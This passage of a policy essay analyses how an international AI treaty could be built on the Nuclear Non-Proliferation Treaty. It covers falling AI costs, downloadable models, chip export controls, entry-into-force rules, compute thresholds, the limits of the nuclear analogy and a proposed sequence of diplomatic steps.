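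Falling costs are a more basic problem. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at the average rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower rate of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Both estimates are for the cost of using a model, so they do not show that training one has become cheaper at the same rate.

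Developers also publish some models for anyone to download, and export rules cannot recall them. The NPT's sponsors did not face this problem with reactors, which could not be copied so freely. In 2025, the best downloadable models that could run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. An outsider without access to data-centre chips could therefore run models roughly as capable as those the leaders had a year earlier.

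Better algorithms also make chip denial less effective at limiting training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Belfield warned in 2024 that significant algorithmic progress would weaken the case for a treaty based on chips. Yet Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic's spending on it has been growing about fourfold a year.

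These two claims can both be true if researchers need large numbers of chips to discover better methods but others need far fewer to copy them. Chip denial would then slow a country that wanted to lead in AI, but do much less to stop one that only wanted to reproduce existing results. So it could support a treaty that set its danger threshold above anything yet built. Once the leaders had passed that threshold, even in secret, their methods might leak, and chip denial would quickly become less useful.

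### What erosion does to the price of joining

Verdier's joining condition, a = z − c − D, shows what is at stake. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Gain from the forbidden AI (z) | Cost of building it (c) | Penalty for staying out (D) | Reward needed (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| AI becomes cheaper | 6 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Chip denial weakens | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
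| Both happen | 6 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Both happen, and the advantage shrinks | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

When both happen, the price of joining rises from 1 to 3.5, and four-fifths of the increase comes from weaker denial. Cheaper AI alone can add at most 1, because the cost cannot fall below zero. Sponsors should worry most about D, and they could support it with penalties that do not depend on chips, such as the trade restrictions in Trager and colleagues' certification plan. The last row covers the case where a technology everyone can afford gives nobody much of an advantage, which may be true of commercial AI but is harder to believe of a system that could disable a rival's defences.

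Raising the offer over time also gives states a reason to wait. A government has little reason to accept now if it expects the sponsors to offer 3.5 times as much in two years. The sponsors could counter this by giving early members something latecomers would not get, such as a seat on the body that sets the limits. They would also have to refuse later exemptions like the one India received in 2008.

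### Starting before everyone has joined

Japan ratified the NPT almost eight years after it opened for signature, and the treaty took twenty months just to enter into force. At the rate Epoch AI reports, the cost of achieving a given AI result falls about 70-fold in twenty months. The pace may also be increasing. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

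An AI treaty could start early with few members, as the NPT did, but those members would restrain themselves while outsiders caught up. Finke estimates the American lead over China at about seven months, so the United States could hardly accept a strict limit and then wait years for China to follow.

Negotiators could instead make entry into force conditional on ratification by named states. A long list is dangerous: the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and thirty years later it was still not in force. India and Pakistan are on the list and have not signed. Naming only the United States and China would give a veto to the two countries that effectively have one anyway. They could deposit their ratifications together, as Washington and Moscow did for the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970.

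Provisional application is faster, because governments agree to apply a treaty, or parts of it, before they ratify it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade operated this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. But a state can usually end provisional application just by announcing that it will not join. It therefore suits duties that are easy to begin and reverse, such as registering chips and declaring data centres. It is less suited to duties such as abandoning a training run, for which a developer would want a firmer promise from its rivals.

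Even a treaty that took effect quickly could soon be out of date. In 2024 Belfield described 10²⁶ operations as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny of a training run. Kaplan reports that most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer. Under a treaty with that threshold, those models would have escaped the extra scrutiny.

Scholefield and colleagues found suggestions for revising such limits as often as every couple of months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel adjust the limit whenever a new model matches the best earlier ones with less computing power. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs base limits partly on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. This measure would reflect improvements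 in algorithms as well as increases in computing power. But Kaplan points out that it leaves out the second stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

Frequent revision would make an AI treaty harder to join. It can't offer the certainty that the NPT's strict amendment rule gave hesitant governments, but it could limit how far experts may move a threshold in a year without members' consent.

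### Where the nuclear comparison misleads

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and collects the main objections to doing so. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and software is harder to detect than uranium. Governments also disagree about the danger of AI, whereas Hiroshima had shown everyone what a nuclear weapon could do. Finke similarly argues that states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk.

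The first objection is probably the most damaging to an accession campaign. Most states gave up little by joining the NPT, but under a strict limit on AI, even countries that could never build a frontier model would forgo the medicines and economic growth that better models might bring. An AI treaty might therefore lack the large, willing majority that the NPT had.

Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, question whether the sponsors are ready. They argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the spread of the bomb. The United States and China have no comparable shared view of what a stable balance in AI would be. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, prefers to compare AI risk to disease. Disease may be a better model for accidents, because an outbreak can harm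 the country where it starts, which gives that country its own reasons to report it. The comparison offers less guidance on a government that deliberately builds a dangerous system.

Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful without being close, for instance by showing what will not work. That is reasonable for diplomacy, because the party rivalries, fear of commercial disadvantage and resentment of foreign pressure that delayed ratification in Bonn and Tokyo had little to do with physics. The comparison is much less reliable for inspection and supply, where the technology matters most.

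### A possible order of steps

The following order is an inference from the nuclear cases and the evidence on chips.

1. The United States and China agree on one limit and a joint starting date. Each also says the same thing in private as in public.
2. The chip suppliers adopt a common export rule before anyone approaches the buyers. Nuclear exporters did this too late to bring in most members.
3. Inspectors test their methods in a few American and Chinese data centres, so that other governments can see the terms before they sign. Companies in every member state get the same protection for their secrets.
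4. Members begin registering chips and declaring data centres provisionally. The limit on training takes effect once the United States, China and a modest number of other states have ratified.
5. The sponsors approach competing hosts together and offer them stated quantities of chips by stated dates, which the NPT never did for nuclear technology.
6. Possible shelters get money and staff for monitoring. Penalties follow if they harbour a forbidden project, whether or not they have signed.

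The first step is the least likely, and the history of the NPT offers little guidance on it because the treaty did not limit its sponsors' own arsenals. If the first step fails, the United States and its allies could still take the second, supplying chips only to states that accept inspections. But China would have no reason to see this as more than the existing export controls, and the United States would keep its limit on training only as long as it felt safely ahead.
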